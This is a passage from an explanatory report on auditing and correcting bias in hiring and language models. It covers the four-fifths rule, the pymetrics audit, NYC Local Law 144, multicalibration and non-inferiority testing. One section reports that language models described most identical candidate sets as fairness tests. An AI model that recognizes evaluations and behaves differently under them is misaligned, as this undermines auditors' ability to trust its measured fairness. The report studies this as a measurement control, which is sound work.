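These are excellent results, although the researchers were testing their own method. The method is also limited in practice because changing the recorded sex affects a model only if the model uses sex as an input, which the law sometimes forbids.

For image–text models, Gerych and colleagues propose rotation instead of projection. Their method replaces the component that is closer to one sex with one of the same length that is equally close to both. Because the total length stays the same, associations along directions at right angles to gender do not grow.

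They tested this by correcting only for gender in a task where a model judges hair colour from photographs of celebrities. The table shows the difference in accuracy between groups, in percentage points. The FairerCLIP method requires extra training.

| Attribute | No correction | Projection | Rotation | FairerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (the target) | 17.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| Age | 1.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 13.5 |
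| Skin tone | 5.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Nose shape | 5.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 13.5 |

Rotation narrowed the gender gap most and had smaller side effects than projection on age and nose shape. But it widened the skin-tone gap by 3.6 points, a worse result than projection's. The proof guarantees that rotation preserves unrelated associations in the model's representation of images and text, but not that accuracy will be equal on a particular task.

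### Do the findings apply to current models?

Model size is not much of an obstacle to applying these results to models that predict from tables of records. Xiao and colleagues included two newer kinds of model than Chen and colleagues had, and the choice of correction still made a big difference. The benchmark data are a greater limitation, because a bank or welfare agency will have different records and more than two attributes to consider. It can't assume that a method with small side effects on these five data sets will have equally small ones on its own data.

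The language models in these studies are much further from current ones. The three studies of spillover between stereotypes tested nothing larger than Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion adjustable settings, or parameters. Some of the damage probably shrinks as models get larger, since Chand and colleagues found that coherence generally fell more in the smaller models they tested. Their figure of 31.5% is therefore not a reliable estimate for a leading chatbot.

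Developers also train current assistants on many kinds of examples at once, whereas these experiments targeted one attribute at a time. For those assistants, the closest equivalent to an untargeted attribute is one that rarely appears in the safety training. Age and disability may be such attributes, which would fit the shifts against older and disabled applicants in the previous section, but those studies could not separate the effects of training against racial or sex bias from those of the rest of post-training.

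## Disparities that averages hide

Averages over groups can hide much bigger failures than the drop in accuracy on ambiguous questions described in the previous section. For example, an employer can select Black and white applicants at the same rate, and men and women at the same rate, even while rejecting every Black woman who applies.

### Equal rates by race and by sex

Suppose 400 people apply for 200 places, and the employer's model selects every Black man and every white woman, but nobody else:

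| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both races | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

An auditor who compares the races and then the sexes can find no gap even when half the applicants had no chance because of their combination of race and sex. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

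Engineers can produce this disparity without intending to. If they require only that selection rates match by race and by sex, this model meets the requirement, and they may well choose it if it is the most accurate one that does. Real cases are less extreme. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in later experiments by Kearns and colleagues, common corrections, including reweighting, often equalised results on each attribute but left substantial gaps between subgroups. This is compatible with the evidence in the previous section that reweighting for two attributes together usually narrows the widest subgroup gap, since a narrower gap can still be large.

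### The four-fifths rule

This employer would pass the usual American test for bias in hiring. Under Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) guidelines, an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of *adverse impact*. The rule covers "any race, sex, or ethnic group", and the guidelines call for records by sex and by race but not for combinations of the two. In the example, the ratio is 1 for both races and both sexes, but 0 for Black women and white men.

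The rule has exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A common significance test is

z = (higher rate − lower rate) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the two groups really had the same chance of selection, z would reach 1.96 in one direction or the other only about 5% of the time.

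Suppose an employer selects 300 of 500 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.77, so this is adverse impact. If the employer had instead selected 18 of 40 Black applicants, the rates would be the same, but z would be 1.86 and the gap would not be significant. The test is therefore weakest for small groups, and a group gets smaller each time an auditor divides it by another attribute.

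The federal government may soon abandon the rule. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. This goes well beyond the department's case against Colorado because it concerns federal law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October the EEOC sent the White House a plan to rescind the guidelines, for its review. Even without the guidelines, the calculation would be a convenient way to find disparities.

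### 1,746 positions screened by one vendor

The best evidence of how averages hide disparities in real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

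The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, and employers seldom look at the rest.

Across all positions, the models recommended 53.3% of applications from Asian people, 52.5% from Black people, 56.8% from Hispanic people and 58.3% from white people. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. In an earlier analysis, pymetrics had also combined all positions and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

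But no applicant applies to all 1,746 positions, and the federal guidelines concern the selection process for a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because some of the hundreds of positions would look discriminatory by chance, they also corrected for multiple tests, limiting the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5%.

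| Group | Recommended across all positions | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 39,986 (25.87%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 2,081 (1.56%) |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 5,232 (0.82%) |

Without the correction for multiple tests, the count for Black applicants would have been 136 positions, or 17.6%.

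If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in each of these 82 positions, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications would have passed. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the same calculation gives 29,320 more recommendations and an average gap of about 25 points.

The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, states that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one was 30.7%. The summary also states that the tools "increase racial bias", which the study cannot establish because it does not compare the tools' decisions with those the same employers would have made without them.

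### How pooling hides a gap

Opposite gaps can cancel out in an average. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so its overall rate of recommending them looks normal.

A gap can also disappear from an average without any favouritism in the other direction. Suppose 80 Black and 20 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and a model recommends 80% of each group. Another 20 Black and 80 white people apply for finance jobs, and the model recommends 20% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white applicants. Overall, it recommends 68 of 100 Black applicants and 56 of 100 white applicants. The pooled figures suggest an advantage for Black applicants, but neither type of job favours them, and their impact ratio in finance is 0.4.

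Even grouping similar jobs hid much of the problem at pymetrics. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged the results within occupations, only architecture and engineering still had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The résumé audits of language models described earlier also average over many jobs, so a small overall gap does not rule out large gaps for particular jobs.

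Dividing applicants by both race and sex reveals more disparities. Only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women as a whole, but 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. For Black men the figure was 35.43%.

The models recommended 53.0% of Black women's applications and 52.0% of Black men's, so this doesn't mean that Black women did much worse than Black men. The 43.84% also isn't directly comparable with the 25.87% for all Black applicants. The most selected of eight subgroups will usually have a higher rate than the most selected of four racial groups, so every ratio tends to fall. For example, the average ratio for white applicants was 0.96 when the researchers compared races, but 0.92 for white men and 0.91 for white women when they compared subgroups.

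### What the pymetrics data leave open

Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, so Bommasani and colleagues could not count everyone affected and had to leave out positions with too little data. They expect that this led them to underestimate the total amount of adverse impact, which is probably right for the number of people affected. But the percentages could be too high or too low, depending on how the models treated people who withheld their race compared with those who reported it.

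Pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model before an employer uses it. In a study the company funded, researchers inspected seven of the models and confirmed that they had been trained under a constraint to avoid adverse impact. The disparities therefore remained despite an attempt at correction, but there is no evidence that the correction caused them. Testing that would require running uncorrected versions of the models on the same applicants.

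A correction could fall short if the people who apply for a job differ from those in the data used to check the model. The average impact ratio for Black applicants across positions was 0.84, so even a small difference could push a position below 0.8. The study has no information on how well anyone later did the job, so it can't show whether the rejections were justified or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model.

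Comparing groups can also miss harm to individuals. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected every time. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected every time. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a bad session can count against someone in every application during that period.

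These people were suitable for some positions. When 495 of the models assessed 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But an applicant would need to try about 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. This can happen to people of any race or sex, so an audit of protected attributes might never detect it.

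### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires auditors to calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group. Auditors must also do this for combinations of the two, such as Black women and white men, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*.

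The employer in the opening example would therefore have to publish an impact ratio of 0 for both Black women and white men, but it could keep using the model because the law sets no minimum ratio.

The law also allows auditors to pool data from different jobs and employers, which largely defeats the purpose of checking combinations. If an auditor pooled all the pymetrics data, the lowest ratio among the eight subgroups would be 51.9 ÷ 58.3 = 0.89, for Asian women. The published summary would contain no sign of the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require separate results for each position.

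For software that only gives scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a gap among the highest scorers. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median but nearly all of the highest scores go to men, an employer who interviews the top 10% will interview few women.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

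Nearly all the impact ratios in a set of audits can pass while many of the audits contain a failure. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), found 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The other 4% is about 15 low ratios, or more than one per report on average.

Missing data make the published ratios even less reliable. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated how much this could change the ratios by assuming that all the missing people belonged to one group. Suppose an employer selected 50 of its 100 known Asian applicants and has another 50 applicants of unknown race. If all 50 are Asian, the true selection rate for Asian applicants is between 33% (50 of 150) and 67% (100 of 150). If the most selected group's rate is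 60%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.11.

Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the missing people have the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else.

Some audits contained hardly any evidence. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real applicants. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which would give every group similar results whatever the software did. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many reports had no ratios for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants. The law does not cover age or disability.

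Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, but the other companies didn't necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

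The city has also made little effort to find out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

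### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Local Law 144 specifies which combinations of attributes auditors have to check, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 subgroups. Including groups defined by only some of those attributes, such as older women of any religion, brings the total to more than 59,000.

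Kearns and colleagues proposed searching for the worst-treated subgroup instead of checking a fixed list. They call a model fair if, for every subgroup in a large collection,

subgroup's share of all people × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ (gamma) is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. In the opening example, Black women are a quarter of the applicants, and their selection rate is 0% compared with 50% overall. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which would fail any reasonable tolerance. An auditor can check false positive rates in the same way by looking only at people who do not have the property being predicted.

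To run the search, the auditor tries to predict the model's decisions from people's protected attributes. In the example, knowing only an applicant's race, or only their sex, lets the auditor guess the decision correctly half the time, which is no better than chance. But the rule "the model rejects Black women and selects everyone else" is right for 300 of the 400 applicants. If a rule predicts better than chance, the people it picks out are treated differently.

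Kearns and colleagues also describe a way to train a fairer model, as a game between two programs called the Learner and the Auditor:

1. The Learner trains the most accurate model it can.
2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap.
3. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the Learner trains again with a penalty for treating that subgroup differently.
4. The two programs repeat this many times, and the final system chooses at random among the models from the different rounds.

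The process provably approaches the most accurate system that meets the fairness requirement, provided that both programs can solve their part of the problem. But the final system chooses among models at random, so two identical applicants may get different answers, which an employer might find hard to explain to the one it rejected.

Kearns and colleagues proved that the Auditor's task, finding an unfair subgroup, is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance even if no perfect rule exists. For many kinds of rules, no known method is both fast and guaranteed to succeed. Ordinary machine learning methods often work well in practice, but a badly treated subgroup may still exist when they find none.

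The definition also does little to protect very small subgroups. If a model selects 50% of applicants overall but rejects everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1% of them, the weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which a tolerance of 0.01 would allow.

Auditors who don't allow for subgroup size can easily mistake chance differences for bias. Suppose a model selects people by tossing a coin, and an auditor has 100 applicants in each of 1,024 subgroups. The lowest selection rate would typically be about 34% and the highest about 66%, a ratio of roughly 0.5, although the model treats everyone the same. The auditor would need data on new applicants to find out whether the subgroups with low rates really do worse.

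### Multicalibration

Equal selection rates are not the only thing an auditor can demand of every subgroup. A score is *calibrated* if 70% really means a 70% chance, a standard that Kleinberg and colleagues applied to whole groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced *multicalibration*, which requires this within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. Roughly, for every group S and every score v,

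|share of people in S with score v who have the property − v| ≤ α

where α (alpha) is the permitted error.

Suppose a model gives all 400 applicants in the opening example a 50% chance of doing the job well:

| Subgroup | Would do the job well | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 70 of 100 | 50% | 70% |
| White women | 70 of 100 | 50% | 70% |
| Black women | 30 of 100 | 50% | 30% |
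| White men | 30 of 100 | 50% | 30% |

The original score is calibrated for each race and for each sex, because exactly half of the people in each would do well. It is wrong by 20 points for every subgroup. A developer can correct it as follows:

1. Within each group, collect the people who have similar scores.
2. Compare their average score with the share who actually have the property.
3. If the difference is larger than α, move all of their scores by that difference.
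4. Start again, because moving one group's scores may have disturbed the calibration of an overlapping group, and stop when no difference larger than α remains.

These adjustments can't go on for ever. Moving the scores of a share s of all people by the right amount d lowers the average squared error of the predictions by s × d². In the example, each of the four adjustments lowers the error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, and together they lower it from 0.25 to 0.21. If a developer ignores sets that contain less than 1% of people and differences below five points, every adjustment lowers the error by at least 0.000025, so a model that starts with an error of 0.25 needs at most 10,000 adjustments.

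Unlike many of the corrections in earlier sections, each step makes the predictions more accurate overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that the resulting model only needs to be slightly more complicated than the descriptions of the groups it covers.

However, the method needs a lot of data. If a subgroup has 200 members and their scores fall into ten bands, each band has about 20 people, and the share who do well could easily differ from the score by 10 percentage points or more by chance. The guarantee therefore covers only large groups. In the worst case, finding a badly calibrated group among a huge number of possible groups is also as hard as finding an unfairly treated one.

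Developers also need to know who did well, but employers usually learn this only about the people they hire. If managers underrate Black women's work, the method will reproduce those low ratings.

Even with perfect data, accurate scores do not guarantee equal selection. An employer who uses the adjusted scores in the table and selects everyone above 50% will take all the Black men and all the white women and nobody else, as in the opening example. The employer will turn away 60 Black women and white men who would have done the job well. Selecting half of each subgroup would include some Black women and white men, but if the employer had only these scores, the expected number of good workers among the 200 selected would drop from 140 to 100. To find more of the 60 without losing good workers elsewhere, the employer would need information that distinguishes between people in the same subgroup,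 such as a sample of their work.

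## How to test that a correction has not moved harm

Many of the corrections described so far narrowed the gap their designers were tracking, but harm appeared where nobody had checked, such as among full-time parents in Amsterdam. The UK government warns in its guidance *LLM Bias* that without rigorous evaluation, a team cannot know whether a correction has reduced bias or shifted it to a less visible form.

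An organisation can test for this in eight steps, whether it uses a prediction model or a language model:

1. Before testing, write down the groups and subgroups to compare, the measures to use, and the largest loss that any group may suffer.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same cases.
3. Report each group's own result before and after, and then the gaps, with a sign that shows which group is ahead.
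4. Break the results down by context, such as the type of job.
5. For every group, test whether the loss is smaller than the limit written down in advance.
6. Check the test itself, using comparisons where the right answer is known.
7. Repeat the test on new cases that played no part in designing the correction.
8. Keep measuring after release, and decide beforehand what result would lead to withdrawal.

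### What to decide in advance

Because fairness measures conflict, an auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes the correction look good or bad. Naming the measure in a written plan before the test prevents this. *LLM Bias* also recommends that organisations record the reasons for each threshold and who approved it.

The test plan should include groups that the correction does not target, especially those made up mostly of people it could disadvantage. If a correction favours women, for example, the auditor should check any disadvantaged group that consists mainly of men. Software that searches for the worst-treated subgroup can suggest other groups to check, but the auditor has to confirm its findings on cases that the search did not use.

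A test should record the direction of each gap, because a correction can overshoot. Suppose a language model has a bias score of +0.3, where a positive score means its text leans towards men, and a correction changes the score to −0.2. The Stereotype Index, one of the measures in *LLM Bias*, squares the bias score, so it would fall from 0.09 to 0.04 and look like a plain improvement, although the text now leans towards women.

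A gap on its own also hides levelling down, so the auditor should report each group's own rate next to it.

The test cases should include both people who should be accepted and people who should be turned down. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit method from the staffing company ManpowerGroup that includes both, so it can detect when a model demotes a qualified person or promotes an unqualified one.

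### Comparing two versions on the same people

Suppose an employer changes its screening model so that it rejects fewer women, and wants to know whether the change has hurt older applicants. It takes 400 past applicants over 45 whom its recruiters judged suitable, and runs both versions of the model on all of them:

| | New version selects | New version rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version selects | 208 | 32 | 240 |
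| Old version rejects | 14 | 146 | 160 |
| Total | 222 | 178 | 400 |

The share selected falls from 60% to 55.5%. *McNemar's test*, a standard test for before-and-after comparisons, ignores the 354 people who got the same answer both times and uses only the 46 whose answer changed. If the correction made no difference to older applicants as a group, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like 46 tosses of a coin. With b for the number who lost a place and c for the number who gained one,

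χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (32 − 14)² ÷ 46 = 7.04

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 7.04 less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008), so the loss is probably real. When only a few answers change, the auditor should instead calculate the exact probability of such an uneven split. Paraschou and colleagues used McNemar's test to show that training against gender bias had made their models less accurate on ambiguous questions about physical appearance.

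If the employer had tested each version on a separate group of 400 people and got the same two percentages, the result would not have been significant, because a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five.

Comparing groups on different cases can also make a bias appear where none exists. Vohra and Ravikiran, whose audit of five recent models found no significant differences between groups, also tried rewording their instructions. Under one new wording, candidates with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale, and those with white names averaged 3.43. But the researchers' schedule had accidentally given Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the others. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the new wording had no detectable effect on the gap.

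A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the auditor should run the old version twice to see how many answers change without any correction. The auditor should also count unreadable answers separately. Before its extra training, the Mistral model that Paraschou and colleagues tested often ignored an instruction to reply with a single letter. On ambiguous questions about race, the training raised its rate of valid replies by about 8%. Some of the model's gain in accuracy may therefore come from following the instruction more often, rather than from becoming less biased.

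### Why "no significant worsening" is not enough

The employer also runs both versions on 100 suitable applicants with disabilities. Nine lose their place and five gain one, a net loss of four percentage points. This is nearly as large as the older applicants' loss, but it is far from significant (p = 0.42). If the employer reported "no significant worsening" for disabled applicants, it would be relying on a sample too small to reliably detect a loss of this size.

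A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The auditor states the largest tolerable loss in advance, called the *margin*, and assumes that the real loss is at least that large until the data show otherwise. For n people tested on both versions,

loss = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

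upper limit = loss + 1.645 × standard error

A group passes if the upper limit is below the margin. If the real loss were as large as the margin, the group would pass only about 5% of the time. For the older applicants, the upper limit is 4.5 + 1.645 × 1.68 = 7.3 points. Here are the results for three groups with a margin of three points:

| Suitable applicants | Number | Lost a place | Gained a place | Net loss, in points | McNemar p-value | Upper limit, in points | Result |
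|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45 | 400 | 32 | 14 | 4.5 | 0.008 | 7.3 | Fail |
| Disabled | 100 | 9 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.42 | 10.1 | Fail |
| Men | 4,000 | 120 | 80 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 1.6 | Pass |

The men's loss is highly significant and the disabled applicants' loss is not significant, so an employer who relied on McNemar's test alone would worry about the men and overlook the disabled applicants. But the men's loss is almost certainly smaller than two points, while the disabled applicants' loss could be as large as ten.

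The employer has too little data to tell whether the correction harmed disabled applicants, so failing the test does not prove that it did. If the correction made no difference to them on balance, and 14% of their answers changed, as happened here, the employer would need to test about 960 disabled applicants for an 80% chance of passing. Few employers have that many, so most may have to pool data with others or write realistic test applications.

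Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. A margin of three percentage points means accepting that up to three in every hundred suitable people might lose a chance of a job, and the people who face that risk have a good claim to be consulted about it. The no-harm rule described earlier implies a margin of zero, but a group could then pass the test only if the data showed that it had gained.

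Vohra and Ravikiran used a similar method, an equivalence test, to see how large an effect their non-significant results ruled out. They took their margins from an earlier study of charitable aid, in which models rated Black claimants 0.090 points higher than white claimants when judging one appeal at a time. In hiring, the new audit could rule out an advantage that large, since its upper limit was 0.084 points.

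Rankings were harder to test. The margin was 0.067 places, and the first 150 sets of four candidates could not rule out a penalty against Black candidates of up to 0.174. After the researchers added another 600 sets, that limit fell to 0.052, below the margin. They decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker, though they disclosed it. For lending and medical triage, the smallest differences that the ranking test could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so the lack of a significant difference in those areas is little evidence against penalties as small as the one in the charity study.

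### Small groups and many comparisons

The margin of error for a percentage depends mainly on the number of cases. For a proportion p among n independent cases, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

StereoSet, the sentence test described earlier, has 78 questions about religion, so a result near 50% on them has a margin of error of 11 points either way. For its 976 questions about race, the margin is three points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Asking the model the same 78 questions repeatedly does not help much, because it adds no new ones.

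An auditor who checks many groups can get too many false alarms. Even if a model treats everyone alike, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 36 tests produce 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0014. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also misses many real differences.

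The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that count as findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank × 5% ÷ the number of tests. The last one that falls at or below its threshold counts as a finding, and so does every smaller one. Suppose an auditor makes ten comparisons, and the five smallest p-values are these:

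| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without a correction, all five p-values would count as significant. Two remain significant under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg includes the third p-value, even though it is above its own threshold, because the fourth is below its threshold.

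Both corrections for multiple testing make real harm harder to establish. A company could exploit this by comparing dozens of groups that nobody expects the model to affect, so that a real loss for one group might no longer count as significant. Non-inferiority tests avoid this problem if the company may release the bias correction only when every group passes. Adding groups can then never make it easier for a harmful correction to pass, so the auditor does not need to adjust for the number of tests. However, a harmless correction may well fail for some group by chance. The sensible response is to collect more data on that group rather than drop it from the plan.

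### When the test itself creates the result

Even a large audit can mislead if the model reacts to how the auditor asks the question. In the charity study, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking several appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to find out whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and triage. They found no such reversal, but they did find that features of the test can matter as much as the candidates' race or sex.

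The order in which candidates are listed is one such feature. When the models ranked four candidates of differing quality, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between demographic groups, though the margin of error is too wide to tell which is really larger. If an auditor happened to list women first when testing the new version of a model and men first when testing the old one, the effect of order could easily be mistaken for an effect of the correction.

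Ties can also make a model look fair without showing how it would rank candidates who really differ. When four applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the names suggested the same race and sex and only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. The instructions allowed ties, and the models evidently gave them because the applications were otherwise the same.

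When the researchers asked the models to say in their own words what each request was for, the models described 89% of the identical sets as tests of fairness or bias, including those where only a hobby differed, but only 2% of the sets where candidates differed in quality. When given a list of possible purposes instead, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the sets where candidates differed in quality, and for 74% of similar sets in which every name suggested the same race and sex. An auditor who used only the list would have concluded, probably wrongly, that the models recognized the disguised tests.

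Each of these problems calls for a control:

| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Put each group in each position equally often | Taking an advantage for the first candidate as an advantage for a group |
| Rank candidates who differ in quality, and give each group the same mix | Taking a tie between identical texts as proof of fairness |
| Add a placebo, in which all the candidates belong to one group | Taking chance as bias |
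| Plant a disparity of known size | Taking an insensitive test as proof of a fair model |
| Use the real system's instructions and answer format | Assuming that a result for ratings also holds for rankings |

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10 in their triage rankings, and the audit measured them as 0.48, 0.19 and 0.08. The margin of error for the smallest included zero, so they could trust their rankings to reveal large disparities, but not ones as small as those in the charity study.

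A test can also flag a placebo. Yashwant and colleagues tried their method on 100 invented candidates for five jobs, with nine measures and ten versions of each candidate. One of the borderline findings concerned the neutral version, which contained no signal of group membership. An auditor who sees this should be suspicious of other borderline findings on the same measure.

### When nobody recorded who belongs to which group

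These tests assume that the auditor knows each person's group. Often nobody does, because the law restricts asking or people prefer not to answer. At pymetrics, which screens applicants with games, only 40% of applicants reported their race.

An auditor can calculate the best and worst cases by assuming that all the missing people belong to one group, as researchers did for New York's hiring audits, but the resulting range may be too wide to be useful. The alternative is to guess people's groups from their names or addresses. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to how the model treats people, they shrink the gap in a predictable way:

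measured gap = true gap × (share of "A" guesses that are right + share of "B" guesses that are right − 1)

Suppose a model selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, and the group labels are guesses that are right for 80% of the people given each label. The people labelled A then have a selection rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%, and those labelled B have a rate of 22%. The measured gap is six percentage points instead of ten.

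Wrong guesses about people's groups can also hide harm caused by a correction. Suppose 20% of the people labelled B actually belong to A. If B loses five points and A gains five, the people labelled B will appear to lose only 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. An auditor who relies on guesses should use a stricter margin, or check the guesses against a sample of people who have stated their group.

Wrong guesses about race can also exaggerate a gap. A model might select 30% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants with common names, but only 10% of Black applicants with distinctively Black names. If half of the Black applicants have distinctive names, the model selects 20% of Black applicants overall, and the true gap is 10 percentage points. Software that guesses race from names would count the Black applicants with common names as white and measure a gap of 20 points.

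Auditors can avoid guessing people's group by assigning it themselves in test cases, as in the résumé audits. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* used names to signal two genders and four racial or ethnic groups across 66 kinds of task, mainly in English. It tested *first-person fairness*, meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot. OpenAI acknowledges that not everyone shares their name and that other information about a user probably matters too. Names are also a weak signal, so a model may pass the test and still treat people differently when they mention their race or write in a dialect.

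### Measuring after release

Amsterdam's model gave balanced results on old applications but showed the opposite bias in the live pilot, so passing a test before release is not enough. *LLM Bias* recommends checking a sample of live cases, using past results to set a normal range, and alerting staff when a measure stays outside it. For critical uses, it recommends software that automatically restores the last version known to be fair.

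Small groups are difficult to monitor monthly. If 30 disabled people apply each month, their selection rate has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points, so a monthly alert would either miss serious harm or constantly raise false alarms. The auditor could combine a year of results instead, but would then notice a problem much later.

It also helps to keep running the old version in the background and record what it would have decided. If a gap widens in both versions, the applicants have probably changed. If it widens only in the new one, the correction is the more likely cause.

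Restoring the old version can also cause harm. If an employer withdraws a correction for bias against women because it hurt older applicants, women face the original bias again. The plan should therefore state whom each version disadvantages, so that whoever responds to the alert understands the choice.

### What laboratories and governments report

Companies that develop the most capable language models publish *system cards*, which describe the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes results on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias described earlier. A positive bias score means the model's errors follow stereotypes more often than they contradict them, and a negative score means the reverse.

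| Model | Correct when the evidence is clear | Correct when nobody can tell | Bias score, clear questions | Bias score, ambiguous questions |
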